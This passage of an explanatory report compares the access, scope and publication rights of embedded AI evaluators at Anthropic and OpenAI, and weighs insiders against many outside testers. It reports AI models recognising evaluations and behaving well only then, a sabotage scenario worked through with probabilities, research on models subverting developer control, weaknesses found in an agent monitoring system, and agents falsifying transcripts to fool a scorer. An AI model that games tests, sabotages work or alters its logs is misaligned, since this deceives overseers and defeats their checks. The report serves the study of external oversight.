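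Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work on these terms. Other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in enough detail to compare them with Anthropic's.

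| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, with six staff | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A few models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI; raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
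| Right to publish | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Who pays | Donors fund METR; Anthropic supplies equipment and office space | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and office space |

The other OpenAI assessors have different tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone could detect it. METR can set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this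 looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire is therefore probably the weakest independent check of the four, though its work may still be useful.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know where its access fell short. It hopes for broader access in early 2027.

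Some of the restrictions could matter a great deal. Transluce's terms bar its evaluators from publishing findings about internal models, such as the main model in the Hugging Face breach. Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. In the Earnest lending case, by contrast, officials with legal powers obtained employees' messages, which were some of the most revealing evidence.

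OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that customers need when deciding whether to use a model.

### What the first reports could show

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in early November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive other data that readers of the public version did not have.

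The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows that the public may see little of the evidence. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might reasonably disagree with METR.

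Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, yet Anthropic made no redactions. They had seen only the company's internal Risk Report, which probably contained fewer secrets than the material METR's later team could examine. A stronger right to publish therefore doesn't guarantee that readers learn more, because deeper access also gives the company more to withhold.

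Cotra (2026), one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should aim to publish their evidence as well as their verdicts, because the science of these risks is too immature for them simply to certify that a company is safe. If they publish their evidence, other scientists can form their own views, rival companies can copy methods that work, and everyone can see which evaluators are too lenient. Cotra believes that a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret it about as well as its investigators can. The redactions in the November assessment may be justified, but they mean that its readers have to take METR's judgement on trust much more.

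A regulator or a second evaluator could check the unredacted version of such a report without making it public. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This arrangement provides a check on the company's managers but keeps the evidence within OpenAI's structure.

Evaluators with negotiated access had made critical findings before the autumn agreements. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about AI systems that automate research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and METR reports that this exposed several new vulnerabilities. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have tested that system.

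### When a model recognises a test

Good test results are weaker evidence if a model can detect that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in real use. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen's diesel cars as an example of how companies can manipulate tests. The cars' software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this, but an AI model might learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

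Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage its user's work if it had the opportunity. The evaluator has a test that every harmless model passes. The test catches 90% of models that would commit sabotage, provided those models can't tell the test from real use. If the model passes, the chance that it would commit sabotage falls to about 1%.

Suppose a model that would commit sabotage recognises the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. When it doesn't recognise the test, it still escapes detection a tenth of the time, so it passes 82% of the time overall. A pass then lowers the evaluator's estimate of the chance that the model would commit sabotage only from 10% to about 8%. Repeating the test helps only if the model sometimes fails to recognise it. Even a thousand passes may not show how the model behaves outside tests.

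OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document released with the model in November 2026, reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. These signs do not show that the model would misbehave in real use, but they make it harder to rule that out with tests alone.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. An AI-written summary on PulseAugur lists test awareness (a model recognizing that it is being tested) among METR's concerns about that assessment, so access to the full report had not resolved that concern.

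Embedded evaluators can also study models doing real work. Apollo Research plans to examine whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion during internal use, where the setting looks less like a test. It will also study whether the models' reasoning would reveal such an attempt. Evaluators with access to a model's internal activity could search it for signs of deception, although in experiments this worked much better for familiar kinds of lies than for new ones.

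Records of real work can be unreliable too. In the Hugging Face case, agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and worked on ways to falsify them. Investigators found false entries in more than 7% of the transcripts. All of these were small trials that were easy to spot. The investigators found no sign that agents had erased larger actions, but could not rule this out. Evaluators who rely on a company's logs should therefore check them against records the model could not have altered.

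### A few insiders or many outsiders

The best argument for embedded evaluators is that some problems never appear in the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and outsiders can't assess those by testing only the model.

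Critics reply that evaluators with inside access may not be independent enough to use what they see. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with similarly close ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

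METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that it can criticise a company that gives it access. But readers can't know what else it might have published without the need to maintain good relations, and its report on Hugging Face confirms that this need can affect editorial decisions. Funding an evaluator through donations solves only part of the problem, because an evaluator that takes no money from a company still depends on it for access.

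Outside evaluators with less access have more freedom, and there can be far more of them. Vadlamani and colleagues note that no single kind of auditor sees everything, and that researchers and users often notice behaviour that does not emerge in controlled tests. Suppose each of 20 outside groups has a 10% chance of finding a certain fault in a public product. If their chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one group will find it, which is better than one embedded team with a 60% chance. But the 20 groups will never find a fault that exists only in an internal model, and their combined chance will be lower than 88% if they all use similar methods and miss the same things.

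For assessing an approval gap or an unreliable product, many outsiders with genuine records or enough queries may be better than embedded evaluators, and experiments suggest that access to the model's internals does little to improve estimates of a gap. Embedded evaluators are more useful for assessing unreleased models and a company's own safeguards. Access alone is not enough for either group. Evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, says Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

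Bank supervisors have a legal right to examine banks, so a bank cannot send them away after a critical report. A similar right could let AI evaluators keep their depth of access without depending on a company's goodwill. Legislators would still have to decide who qualifies, because a right of access does not remove social ties between evaluators and the people whose work they assess.
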